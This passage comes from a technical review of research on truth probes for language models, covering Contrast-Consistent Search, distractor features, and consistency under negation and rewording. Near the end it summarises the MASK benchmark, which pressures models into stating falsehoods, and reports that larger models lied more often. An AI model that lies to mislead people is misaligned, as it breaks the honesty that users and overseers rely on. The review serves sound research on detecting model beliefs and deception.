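Normalisation rules out the last two rows for a linear probe, for the reason given above. The other six remain possible if the hidden states have enough dimensions. Even a probe that answers all three questions correctly may be detecting digits. With n questions there are 2ⁿ rows, so ten questions give 1,024.

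Actual probes never reach scores of exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem about imperfect ones. For any probe and any question, replacing both scores p with 1 − p reverses the verdict without changing the loss, provided the confidence term is corrected so that it is low for scores near 1 as well as scores near 0. For example, scores of 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.2 and 0.7. The sums, 1.1 and 0.9, are equally far from one, the averaged score changes from 0.75 to 0.25, and the corrected loss is 0.05 in both cases. Anyone can therefore turn a trained probe's verdicts into any other set of verdicts, one question at a time, with the same loss.

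A low loss alone is therefore not evidence that a probe has found truth. But the theorems prove only that such scores exist. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a linear probe may be unable to produce them and that training may not find them, so experiments are needed to determine which feature a probe learns.

### What the probe finds when another feature stands out

Farquhar and colleagues tested this with film reviews. The model read each review twice, once followed by a claim that its sentiment was positive and once by a claim that it was negative. They ended both texts with the same word, either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random for each review. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, CCS had classified the sentiment of ordinary reviews accurately, but its accuracy fell to about 50% when the words were added. Many of the probes instead predicted perfectly which word the text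 ended with. These probes differed from the others only in the random starting values of their weights.

The final word is the same in both members of a pair, but the probe needs a feature on which they differ. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains how the probe can still pick up the word by supposing that the model also represents combinations of features. If D is the average difference between the hidden states of "positive" and "negative" texts, the final word might change this difference slightly, to D + δ after "Banana" and D − δ after "Shed". Normalisation would then subtract D and leave +δ in half of the pairs and −δ in the other half. A probe that reads along δ would give the two members of every pair opposite scores, and the final word would determine which member gets the higher one. Huben (2022), in *My Reservations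 About Discovering Latent Knowledge*, had already suspected that normalisation might be inadequate.

No real dataset would contain such words, so Farquhar and colleagues also tried inserting an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, then gave her opinion of each review, which was again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion well and the actual sentiment badly. With an instruction-tuned version of T5, a comparable effect appeared only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe may only detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word in the proposed answer, so the result doesn't establish that it reads Alice's belief instead of the model's.

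In a subtler version, Alice never gave an opinion on the text in question. Instead, the examples in the prompt showed that Alice, an anti-capitalist, answers wrongly whenever a text is about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla then gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies but were fairly accurate on other topics. This result is less secure because it didn't appear in the instruction-tuned T5, and Laurito and colleagues found high accuracy throughout when they tried to reproduce it on three other models.

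More recent work uses distractions that occur naturally. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on political claims with two unrelated labels, one for whether the claim is correct and one for its political leaning. The prompt stated which of these the model should judge, but most methods found political leaning whichever one the prompt named. On comments from a news site, they similarly found toxicity when the prompt asked about something else. In another test, which mixed solutions to maths problems with political opinions, some of the unsupervised methods learned to tell maths from politics.

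### How little the consistency term contributes

If CCS finds whatever stands out most, the consistency term may contribute little. One way to check is to remove it. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes on Llama-2-7B with only one of the two terms, using five datasets on which the full method is 87% to 100% accurate. Accuracy was 81% to 100% with the confidence term alone and 60% to 70% with the consistency term alone.

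The confidence term was meant only to stop the probe from scoring everything 0.5, but Schouten and Bloem found that preventing this in other ways didn't restore the accuracy. They attribute the difference to variance. Along a direction in which the hidden states hardly vary, every score is close to 0.5, so every pair sums to nearly one whether or not the direction tracks truth. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions with large variance, which in these datasets often include truth. It would also push the probe towards an unrelated feature with equally large variance.

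One proposal is to measure consistency relative to variance. If a probe with weights w is perfectly consistent on a pair of centred hidden states, w·h+ and w·h− cancel, so their sum should be small compared with the individual values. This measure also avoids a problem with negation error, which can be lowered by shrinking the probe's weights without changing any verdict. Probes chosen this way were about as accurate as CCS probes and didn't depend on random starting values.

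Fry and colleagues reached a similar view by building a loss with an adjustable weight λ between 0 and 1:

λ · (mean of [w·(h+ + h−)]²) − (1 − λ) · (mean of [w·(h+ − h−)]²)

Here w has length one. Minimising the part with the sum makes pairs more consistent, and the part with the difference rewards directions that separate the members of each pair. With λ above about 0.9, the result resembles CCS. With λ at zero, consistency plays no role, and the method is close to principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variance. These are the average accuracies on five datasets, in per cent:

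| | Random probe | PCA | CCS | Best λ | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA, encoder | 63.6 | 73.8 | 68.6 | 74.1 | 88.4 |
| UnifiedQA, decoder | 62.9 | 75.3 | 83.1 | 81.8 | 91.4 |
| DeBERTa | 72.9 | 86.1 | 77.4 | 87.4 | 91.4 |
| GPT-Neo | 56.0 | 57.4 | 55.1 | 59.0 | 75.8 |
| Average | 63.9 | 73.1 | 71.1 | 75.6 | 86.7 |

The comparison slightly favors the adjustable loss, because Fry and colleagues used truth labels to choose λ. Comparing PCA with CCS is more useful. CCS was clearly better on UnifiedQA's decoder and clearly worse on DeBERTa, so the consistency requirement sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. Random probes average 63.9% rather than 50% because, as with CCS, researchers may reverse all of a probe's verdicts if that makes them more accurate. Roger found that random probes reach about 75% on some easy datasets, which makes them a better baseline than guessing.

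Farquhar and colleagues also found that the predictions of CCS and PCA matched more often than those of two independent methods of equal accuracy would. In an accompanying online discussion, they estimated a probability above 95% that CCS will not be directly useful for aligning AI systems, and a 70% probability that consistency-based methods without labels in general will not be.

### Dimensions, salience and better normalisation

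A defender of CCS can reply that the theorems allow any labelling, but a linear probe can't produce every labelling because it has only one weight for each number in the hidden state. If hidden states consisted of two numbers, a probe could produce at most 20 of the 1,024 possible labellings of ten questions. In general, a probe with d weights can produce nearly any labelling of up to d questions, about half of the labellings of 2d questions, and a rapidly shrinking share for larger sets.

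This reply is weak for the original experiments. UnifiedQA's hidden states have 1,024 numbers, while most of the datasets had 600 training questions, and COPA, where Roger found contradictory scores, had only 300. Burns and colleagues used several prompts for each question, which adds training pairs, but those pairs resemble one another. With this many inputs and so few questions, a probe can satisfy the loss on the training pairs without finding anything that holds for new ones, and Roger's results seem to be an example.

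With 10,000 varied questions, the same probe could produce fewer than 2^4,800 of the 2^10,000 possible labellings, so low loss on that many pairs would be strong evidence that the labelling isn't arbitrary. But each labelling the probe can produce follows some direction in the hidden states, and that direction could represent political leaning, toxicity or the final word of the text instead of truth. More data helps to rule out an accidental fit, but it doesn't rule out these other features.

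The other main reply is that truth may be the most prominent feature of this kind. It often seems to be on simple statements. Schouten and Bloem report CCS accuracies of 91% to 100% on number comparisons, Spanish translations and the locations of cities. Training also doesn't seem to settle on obscure features. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested a different method, which searches for labels that are logically consistent and easy for the model to predict from one another. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than chance, as they had expected, because nothing in the model connects the sun with a poem's quality.

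However, this makes the success of CCS depend on the dataset. On COPA and on RTE, where the task is to judge whether one text follows from another, Schouten and Bloem's CCS probes were 48% to 59% accurate. Someone with labels can see that these probes failed, but CCS was designed for use without labels, and a failed probe's scores could look as consistent as a successful one's.

Burns suggested that a model might have only a few truth-like features, so one could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because predicting text from the internet rewards a model for representing what many different people and groups believe. Roger trained 20 CCS probes in succession, each with a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones, and their accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, removing the first probe's direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. Burns replied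 that the 20 directions may all sort statements in roughly the same way, in which case the choice between them would hardly matter. Accuracy figures alone can't settle this, because two probes that are each 91% accurate may disagree on up to 18% of statements.

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distractions before training. They average the two hidden states in each pair, which largely cancels whatever distinguishes its members, including truth. They then group similar averages into clusters and normalise each cluster separately. In the example with the extra words, the "Banana" pairs lose D + δ and the "Shed" pairs lose D − δ, so no trace of the word remains for a probe to use. With Mistral-7B, this gave the following accuracies on film reviews:

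| | Inserted word | Alice's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS, usual normalisation | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| CCS, separate normalisation of clusters | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| PCA, usual normalisation | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| PCA, separate normalisation of clusters | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression with truth labels | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The improvement for CCS is large, and nobody has to know in advance what the distraction is. But the distraction has to form visible clusters, and each cluster has to contain a mixture of answers. Normalising a whole dataset stops a linear probe from answering "yes" to every question, and normalising a cluster does the same within that cluster. If all the questions about one topic had the same answer, the procedure would remove truth along with the topic. Laurito and colleagues also say that their method can't distinguish the model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

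### Negating the statement as well as the answer

Averaging guarantees consistency only within the pair being averaged. If a contrast pair consists of "Paris is in France? Yes" and "Paris is in France? No", the formula doesn't guarantee a consistent score for "Paris is not in France". In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (AAAI 2026), Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal use this gap to test CCS probes. They attach "Yes" and "No" to both a statement A and an opposing statement B, which gives four scores. The loss compares "Yes" with "No" for the same statement, so it doesn't directly reward consistency between the scores for A and B.

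If B is the negation of A, then accepting A should amount to rejecting B. Sadiekh and colleagues measure failures of this with a contradiction index:

CI = p(A, Yes) · p(B, Yes) + p(A, No) · p(B, No)

A probe that gives A scores of 0.92 and 0.08 and B scores of 0.11 and 0.89 has an index of 0.17. A probe that accepts both statements, giving A 0.85 and 0.15 and B 0.88 and 0.12, has an index of 0.77. A second measure, polar consistency, compares p(A, Yes) with p(B, No) and p(A, No) with p(B, Yes). It is negative if the same statement gets the higher score for both "Yes" and "No".

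The index rises with uncertainty as well as contradiction. Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 for A and 0.4 and 0.6 for B are perfectly consistent, with no negation error, but the index is 0.48. A probe can lower it just by becoming more confident.

Sadiekh and colleagues applied the test to 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. The statements were harmful or safe claims about social groups rather than plain facts. Larger models had more consistent profiles, and instruction tuning made the treatment of polarity more stable. As a control, they replaced the word "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". This worsened the scores in models that otherwise separated the statements well, so those probes depended on the negation and not just on an extra word in that position.

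The probes may still be separating offensive from inoffensive language. Some of the pairs also aren't logical opposites. "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields" express opposing attitudes, but a model could reject both without contradicting itself. Pairing neutral factual statements with their strict negations would be a better test of belief.

### Relations that the training did not reward

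The features in the table of eight labellings show why a test should use relations that played no part in training. A probe that detects animals satisfies the CCS loss. Joining two statements with "and" exposes it, because "Cats are mammals and 22 + 59 = 237" mentions an animal, so the probe would accept the combination while rejecting one of its parts. For probabilities, the requirement is

p(A) + p(B) − 1 ≤ p(A and B) ≤ the smaller of p(A) and p(B)

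If statement A scores 0.9 and statement B scores 0.8, the statement "A and B" should score between 0.7 and 0.8. Burns and colleagues mention conjunctions for a different purpose, which is to find out without labels which end of the scale means "true". If a probe puts A and B on opposite sides of the cut-off, one of them is false, so "A and B" is false too, and the side where the probe puts it should be the "false" side.

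Testing a probe on a single logical relation is not enough. A probe that detects the absence of digits passes the test with "and", since a combined sentence is free of digits exactly when both its parts are. It fails with "or", because it would label "Cats are mammals or 22 + 59 = 237" false. It also fails with negation when the negation is in the statement itself, because it would label both "22 + 59 = 237" and "22 + 59 is not 237" false. Entailment can also be tested. "Rex is a dog" implies "Rex is an animal", so the second statement should score at least as high as the first. Herrmann and Levinstein's objection to coherence still applies, since a feature that tracks popular belief could pass nearly all of these tests.

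Paraphrase consistency is an independent test of CCS only if the probe wasn't trained on several wordings of each question. Burns and colleagues did train their probes that way. EleutherAI later developed a method related to CCS that rewards a probe for giving paraphrases similar scores, so paraphrase consistency is as circular a test for that probe as negation consistency is for CCS.

Testing on new topics helps because a distraction in one dataset is often missing from another. Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, found that probes trained on easy questions generalized to harder ones, and that probes trained where a model answered truthfully generalized to cases where it didn't. But when Canavan and colleagues trained a probe with labels on simple number comparisons, neither it nor any of their other methods was reliable on their datasets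 with prominent distractions. The new topic should also differ in the features that might mislead the probe. If every dataset contains an expert's opinion, a probe that tracks that opinion rather than the truth will still transfer perfectly.

Training the probe on truth labels is the most direct way to avoid this circularity. Logistic regression has no term that makes the scores for a statement and its negation sum to one, so low negation error on new pairs would be a finding about the hidden states. But if the training data include both a statement and its negation, their opposite labels still teach the probe to separate the two. A cleaner test would be to train on statements without their negations, then report separate scores for both members of new pairs.

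The label-trained probes in the CCS papers don't provide this. Burns and colleagues and Farquhar and colleagues both gave logistic regression the two hidden states of a pair together and trained it to produce a single output, so it could not classify both statements as true.

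## Do probes and answers hold up when a statement is negated?

A probe that scores one sentence at a time can label both a claim and its negation as true, so negation tests its consistency. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) ran this test on a kind of probe that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had published earlier that year. These probes are small neural networks rather than linear classifiers. Azaria and Mitchell trained them on statements labeled true or false about five subjects, such as animals and chemical elements, and found that they also worked on a sixth. Few of the training sentences contained a negation.

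Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes for LLaMA 30B, a model with 60 layers. They read the last word of each sentence at three late layers, trained ten probes for each test and kept the most accurate. They then negated some of the statements about scientific facts and companies, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

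| | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Negated facts | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Negated facts, after training on negated companies | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Negated companies | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
| Negated companies, after training on negated facts | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

On negated facts the probes did worse than guessing, so they had partly swapped true and false. They must also have often given a fact and its negation the same label. Exactly one of the two labels is then wrong, so the share of such pairs is at least the gap between the error rates on the original and negated facts. If the probes were as accurate on the facts that were later negated as on the full set, this share was at least 42% to 45%, depending on the layer.

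Adding negations about the other subject to the training data raised accuracy to between 53% and 63%. Levinstein and Herrmann found this surprisingly poor, because the training data now also included the affirmative version of every test sentence. They concluded that the probes had learned something that correlates with truth in the training data, not truth itself. But the probes tested on negated facts had seen only 550 negated sentences among more than 16,000, or about 3%, so learning how "not" works would hardly have improved their training score.

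A probe trained only on affirmative statements may have learned a feature other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest that it could be "true and contains no negation". A probe that tracked this feature would reject every negated statement and score about 50% on them, since half are true. To score well below 50%, a probe must track a feature that is usually wrong about negated statements, such as whether the claim is true once "not" is removed. That feature is present in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", so a probe that tracked it would be always right on affirmative statements and always wrong on negated ones. Accuracies near 40% suggest that the probes used a mixture of this and other features.

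Levinstein and Herrmann also tried Contrast-Consistent Search on pairs consisting of a statement and its negation. At layer 56, the probe's average score was 0.990 for affirmative sentences and 0.012 for negated ones. These add up to almost exactly one, as they would for a consistent probe, but its accuracy was only 56.8% because it had mostly learned to detect negation. Normalising the affirmative and negated sentences separately prevents this in a linear probe, but this probe was a small neural network, which can separate two groups even when their averages are the same. Ignoring "not" can make a probe fail a negation test, but passing the test doesn't show that a probe detects truth, since it may detect little besides negation.

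### How a probe comes to reverse negated sentences

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the reversal with two directions in the hidden states. They collected true and false statements on six topics, including cities, animals and inventors, and negated each one with "not". They then approximated every hidden state h as

h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average hidden state for sentences of the same topic and polarity, τ is +1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative sentences and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G points from false to true for both polarities. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones.

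Negating a sentence changes the sign of both τ and p, so their product τ·p stays the same. It equals +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". t_P therefore tracks whether the claim is true once the "not" is removed, and a probe that relied on t_P alone would be wrong on every negated sentence.

For example, suppose a probe learns only from affirmative sentences, each hidden state has two numbers, and μ is zero. At an early layer, let t_G be (1, 0) and t_P be (0, 2), so the polarity-sensitive direction is longer. At a middle layer, let t_G be (2, 0) and t_P be (0, 1). The probe's weights are half the difference between the hidden states of true and false affirmative sentences, which is (1, 2) at the early layer and (2, 1) at the middle layer.

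| | Early hidden state | Early score | Middle hidden state | Middle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" (true) | (1, 2) | +5 | (2, 1) | +5 |
| "Paris is in Poland" (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | (−2, −1) | −5 |
| "Paris is not in Poland" (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | (2, −1) | +3 |
| "Paris is not in France" (false) | (−1, 2) | +3 | (−2, 1) | −3 |

The two probes give identical scores to the affirmative sentences, so their training data could not distinguish them. On negated sentences, the early probe has an AUROC of 0 and the middle probe has one of 1. After σ converts the scores to probabilities, the early probe gives 0.99 to "Paris is in France" and 0.95 to "Paris is not in France", a negation error of 0.95. The middle probe's error is 0.04.

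The general rule follows from multiplying out the terms. A probe fitted to affirmative sentences by the difference of means has weights proportional to t_G + t_P, and a negated sentence lies at τ·(t_G − t_P). Its score is therefore proportional to

τ·(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

The probe scores true negated sentences higher than false ones if t_G is longer than t_P, and lower if t_P is longer. If t_G and t_P are equally long, the probe can't separate true negated sentences from false ones.

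Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences solves the problem in the example. At the early layer, the polarity-sensitive part then cancels in the averages, which puts the average true sentence at (1, 0) and the average false one at (−1, 0). The probe classifies all four sentences correctly.

Bürger and colleagues found much the same at layer 12 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. A direction fitted only to affirmative sentences did not accurately separate true negated sentences from false ones. The general direction classified both affirmative and negated sentences well on topics left out of the training data, while the polarity-sensitive direction was nearly always wrong on negated sentences. In that experiment they centred the affirmative and negated sentences separately, which isn't possible for a single sentence.

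They therefore also built a classifier that works on one sentence at a time. It uses the general direction and a separate estimate of polarity, since affirmative and negated sentences need slightly different cut-offs. It also multiplies the truth score by the square root of the number of tokens, because scores shrink as sentences get longer. Its accuracy on new topics averaged 93.9%, but ordinary logistic regression reached 94.5% with the same balanced training data, so the balanced data seem to matter more than the special classifier.

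The logistic regression probe was 94.5% accurate, which limits how often it can contradict itself. If that accuracy is averaged equally over affirmative sentences and their negations, the two error rates add up to 11%. When the probe gives a sentence and its negation the same verdict, it is wrong about exactly one of them, so this can happen in at most 11% of pairs. A CCS probe trained on statements and their negations was 82.3% accurate, so by the same reasoning its limit is 35%.

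The probes were less accurate on statements that joined two claims with "and" or "or", at 75.1% for the special classifier and 70.2% for logistic regression. The general direction may also be a combination of narrower features that would diverge on, for example, French text, a possibility that a reader raised in an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*. Bürger replied that they couldn't rule this out, though the direction had worked on new topics and on lies that a model told in role-playing scenarios.

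### Depth, model size and the polarity problem

If the balance between the two directions decides whether a probe reverses, reversal should depend on the layer. Poulis and colleagues tested this by fitting a probe to affirmative sentences about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onward, the probes separated true from false affirmative sentences almost perfectly, but at layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both affirmative and negated sentences.

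Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction accounts for. At layer 7, the share was about 0.38 for the polarity-sensitive direction and 0.1 for the general one. Both were about 0.33 at layer 12, and by layer 16 the general direction had the larger share. If the directions are roughly at right angles, each share is proportional to the squared length of its direction. The formula then predicts reversed verdicts at layer 7, near-chance performance at layer 12 and correct verdicts later, which fits the results well. An exact match isn't required, because these probes used logistic regression rather than the difference of means.

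Poulis and colleagues conclude that early probes mainly capture polarity and that the model has not yet computed truth. The first claim seems slightly off, because a probe that captured only polarity would give every affirmative sentence the same score, and these probes could already tell "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Poland". More likely, the early layers represent whether the city and country belong together, and later layers combine this with the "not".

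In this model, the two-direction structure that Bürger and colleagues found at layer 12 is a stage in processing. The choice of layer can make a model look consistent or inconsistent even when every probe is nearly perfect on affirmative sentences. Layer choice can't fully explain the failures in LLaMA 30B, because Levinstein and Herrmann read layers near the end of the model, long after the point where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recovered. Their older model, more varied statements, and nonlinear probes could each have contributed.

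*Probing the Geometry of Truth* attributes such failures to the language model instead of the probe. It compares original and instruction-tuned versions of four Llama models, using the same six topics as Bürger and colleagues. For each topic, probes learned from affirmative sentences and then had to classify their negations. The number of topics on which they succeeded rose with the models' general ability:

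| | Layer read | Successful topics, original version | Successful topics, instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 12 or 13 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 13 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 or 13 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

In the more capable models, four kinds of probe, one of them nonlinear, gave nearly the same results. This supports the claim that the model matters more than the type of probe. But the paper counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so a probe succeeds if it ranks a true negated sentence above a false one 51% of the time. In a control experiment, a difference-of-means probe met this standard, with an AUROC of 0.58, on a model with random weights, which contains no knowledge.

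The choice of layer also complicates the comparison. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probes read hidden states close to the layer where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly matched. An affirmative-only probe should be near chance there, and success on four of six topics is not far from chance. A later layer might have given a better result. The total failure of Llama-2-7B and the full success of the tuned 70B model are harder to dismiss, but without results from other layers, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from size.

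### Statements that the model knows nothing about

A negation test usually assumes that the model should accept either a statement or its negation. That is reasonable for statements about Paris, but not for statements about a city the model has never encountered. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that a truth probe should label a statement true if the model's knowledge supports it, false if that knowledge supports its negation, and neither true nor false otherwise.

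The study tested this with statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, along with their negations. Some statements contained invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", so a model can't have learned whether they are true. The study compared several kinds of probe in 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

Probes trained only on true and false statements did poorly on invented ones. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad let these probes abstain by converting their scores into sets of plausible labels and counting a statement as "neither" unless exactly one label remained. The probes still often confidently classified invented statements as true or false. Probes that were also trained on invented statements did substantially better.

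If a probe rejects both "Staakess is in Marbate" and its negation, the model may have no support for either statement. Treating the probe's scores as probabilities would make the pair inconsistent, even though the model need not hold conflicting beliefs. A fair negation test should therefore separate familiar facts from unfamiliar ones. Otherwise, a readout might look inconsistent only because the model lacks knowledge.

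Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the direction for "true" was not the exact opposite of the direction for "false", and they conclude that models represent truth and falsehood asymmetrically. This follows less clearly, because each direction had to separate one category from the other two. Even if the three categories were arranged symmetrically, at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the directions for "true" and "false" would be 120 degrees apart instead of 180. The result is better evidence that "neither" is not just a point halfway between true and false. Even this depends on the invented names, which may stand out because they are strange strings of letters and not because the model lacks the relevant fact.

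### Output probabilities for a claim and its opposite

Language models' outputs often fail the corresponding test. Imel and Qi studied simulations in which models play people who revise their opinions after hearing from others. Each prompt contains a claim, the simulated person's current probability for it and several peers' probabilities. The model replies with a new probability. To test consistency, they replaced the claim with its opposite and changed every probability p to 1 − p. Both prompts contain the same information, so the two replies should add up to one.

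They first tested Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on states from a running simulation and on 48 real claims that fact-checkers had rated as supported or refuted:

| | Average sum of the two probabilities | Average negation error |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, without the source text | 1.18 | 0.19 |
| Real claims | 1.19 | 0.33 |
| Real claims that fact-checkers supported | 1.35 | 0.36 |
| Real claims that fact-checkers refuted | 1.02 | 0.29 |

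For the refuted claims, the average sum is almost exactly right only because errors in opposite directions cancel.

The direction of the errors also varies. When Imel and Qi put the official source text back into the simulation prompts, the average sum fell from 1.18 to 0.89, so the model went from accepting too much to accepting too little. A single correction to the cut-off would improve one condition and worsen the other. By contrast, one new cut-off removed much of the problem for a small model that answers "yes" to everything.

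Real claims can be hard to negate exactly, so Imel and Qi also ran the test on their 24 two-outcome worlds, such as one with a red or blue token. They tested Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B with and without a record stating the outcome. In all three models, switching to the opposite claim caused an error two to ten times larger than the change from a paraphrase.

With the record in the prompt, Qwen's probabilities added up to exactly one in 215 of 288 pairs. The other 73 were off by about 0.67 on average, which brought the average error across all pairs to 0.17. The errors were concentrated in three types of world, which concerned the order of events, membership of a set and whether a number was below a threshold.

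The word "not" can't be the only cause of the errors, since they also appeared in the main test, which used two affirmative descriptions, such as "red" and "blue". Replacing "blue" with "not red" increased the error for Qwen and Llama but reduced it for Gemma. Randomness in the replies doesn't explain the errors. For Llama with the record visible, averaging 80 replies to each prompt still left an error of 0.168, compared with 0.184 for individual pairs of replies.

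Reminding the models that the probabilities of two opposite claims must add up to one didn't reliably help either. The reminder made Gemma more consistent but left Llama's consistency unchanged when the record was visible. Without the record, it increased Qwen's error by about 0.1. Apparently, a model can be given the rule and still not apply it to answers it gives in separate conversations.

These experiments used small models, and the prompts supplied an opinion for the model to revise. The experiments therefore measure how consistently a model uses information in a prompt, which may differ from the consistency of facts it learned in training. But Claude Opus 4.7 also had problems with negated questions, so these problems aren't limited to small models.

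### Using consistency to decide whether a model has a belief

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as believing something only if its answers are consistent. The benchmark measures how often models lie, defined as stating something that differs from what they believe in order to mislead. This requires an estimate of the model's belief that is separate from the statement that may be a lie.

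For each of 1,500 examples, Ren and colleagues pressure the model to make a false statement and separately ask it about the same fact three times neutrally. If the fact has only two possible values, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, they add two indirect questions. Another language model converts each answer into one of the two values. When the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief about the fact and don't count its statement under pressure as a lie.

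Requiring an answer to agree with the others across several questions is a demanding standard, and it avoids treating an unstable answer as a hidden belief. But it tests more than negation, and some conflicts may come from the wording of the indirect questions or from mistakes by the model that sorts the answers. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

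Larger models probably pass these checks more often. An example counts as accurate only if the model has a consistent belief and that belief is correct. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (rank correlation 0.87). Highly capable models tended to be accurate on more than 70% of examples, so they must have been consistent on at least that many. Part of the rise comes from the models knowing more facts, though, so accuracy alone doesn't show how much consistency improved.

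Greater consistency did not make the models more honest. Honesty fell as training compute rose, with a rank correlation of −0.60. A large model's neutral answers may therefore be fairly stable even when its answers under pressure are not, so a comparison with probes would depend on which answers researchers used.

### No direct comparison on the same pairs

None of these studies reports both how often a probe contradicts itself and how often the model's answers do on the same statements and their negations. Bürger and colleagues and Poulis and colleagues tested probes on negated sentences but did not compare them with the model's answers to those sentences. Imel and Qi, and Ren and colleagues, tested answers for consistency without using truth probes. Schouten and colleagues scored both probes and answers on the same material, but their scoring formula rules out negation errors.

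The available results don't allow a direct comparison between probes and answers. The logistic regression probe that Bürger and colleagues trained on both affirmative and negated statements gave a statement and its negation the same verdict in at most about 11% of pairs. When Li and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B's answers, the figure was 12% using the probabilities the model stated and at least 41% using its first-token probabilities. But the probe judged simple facts using an older model's hidden states, while Qwen had to decide whether labels applied to texts. The probe had also been trained on labelled examples of negation.

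Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad came closest to a direct comparison. They tested probes and the models' own answers on the same affirmative and negated sentences, with the models choosing each answer from a list. The models tended to overuse one option. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for instance, chose "false" too often, which would make it label some statements and their negations both false. Some probes still did worse than the models' answers in some settings.

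Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad scored each method by how well its labels matched the correct ones over a whole dataset, so methods with similar scores could still differ greatly in how often they label a statement and its negation both true or both false.

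## Do probes and answers hold up when a statement is reworded or reframed?

The verdict on a statement should reverse when the statement is negated and stay the same when it is reworded. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that if a model's confidence is about the state of the world, it has to be the same for any two phrasings with the same meaning, so a score that changes with the phrasing reflects something else.

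Models often change their answers when a question is reworded. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions, each in its original wording and five paraphrases. Only a minority of the models chose the same option across wordings for nearly every question, and even the most consistent models changed their choice on some.

### Typos, unusual word order and translation

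Haller and colleagues looked in the hidden states for the source of this instability. They tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. True-False consists of simple statements about subjects such as cities and animals. The other three pair a question with a possible answer, and come from MMLU (exam questions), OpenBookQA (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

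They changed one to five characters in the text at random, or inserted stray punctuation as often as every five characters. They rearranged sentences into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, as in "Much to learn, you still have". They also negated sentences, and translated sentences into French and Spanish with a translation model.

To put these changes on one scale, they measured how unfamiliar each version was to the model by its perplexity:

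perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log P(token i | earlier tokens))

N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 10 means each token was, on average, about as hard for the model to predict as a choice among ten equally likely ones. For the OLMo models, whose training data are public, Haller and colleagues confirmed that perplexity was higher for texts whose word sequences were rarer in those data (correlation −0.69). They then plotted AUROC against average perplexity for every version of a dataset and fitted a line. A flat line means true and false statements remain equally easy to tell apart as the wording becomes less familiar.

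On the original True-False statements, both kinds of probe and P(True) had an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama-3.1-8B. The output readout then degraded fastest, with a slope of −0.64, compared with −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.46 for the non-linear one. (The paper's appendix, which the table below follows, gives the two probe figures the other way round.) The difference between output and probes is less than two standard errors, and it doesn't hold across the ten models:

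| Slope on True-False | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.47 | −0.71 | −0.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.49 | −0.45 | −0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
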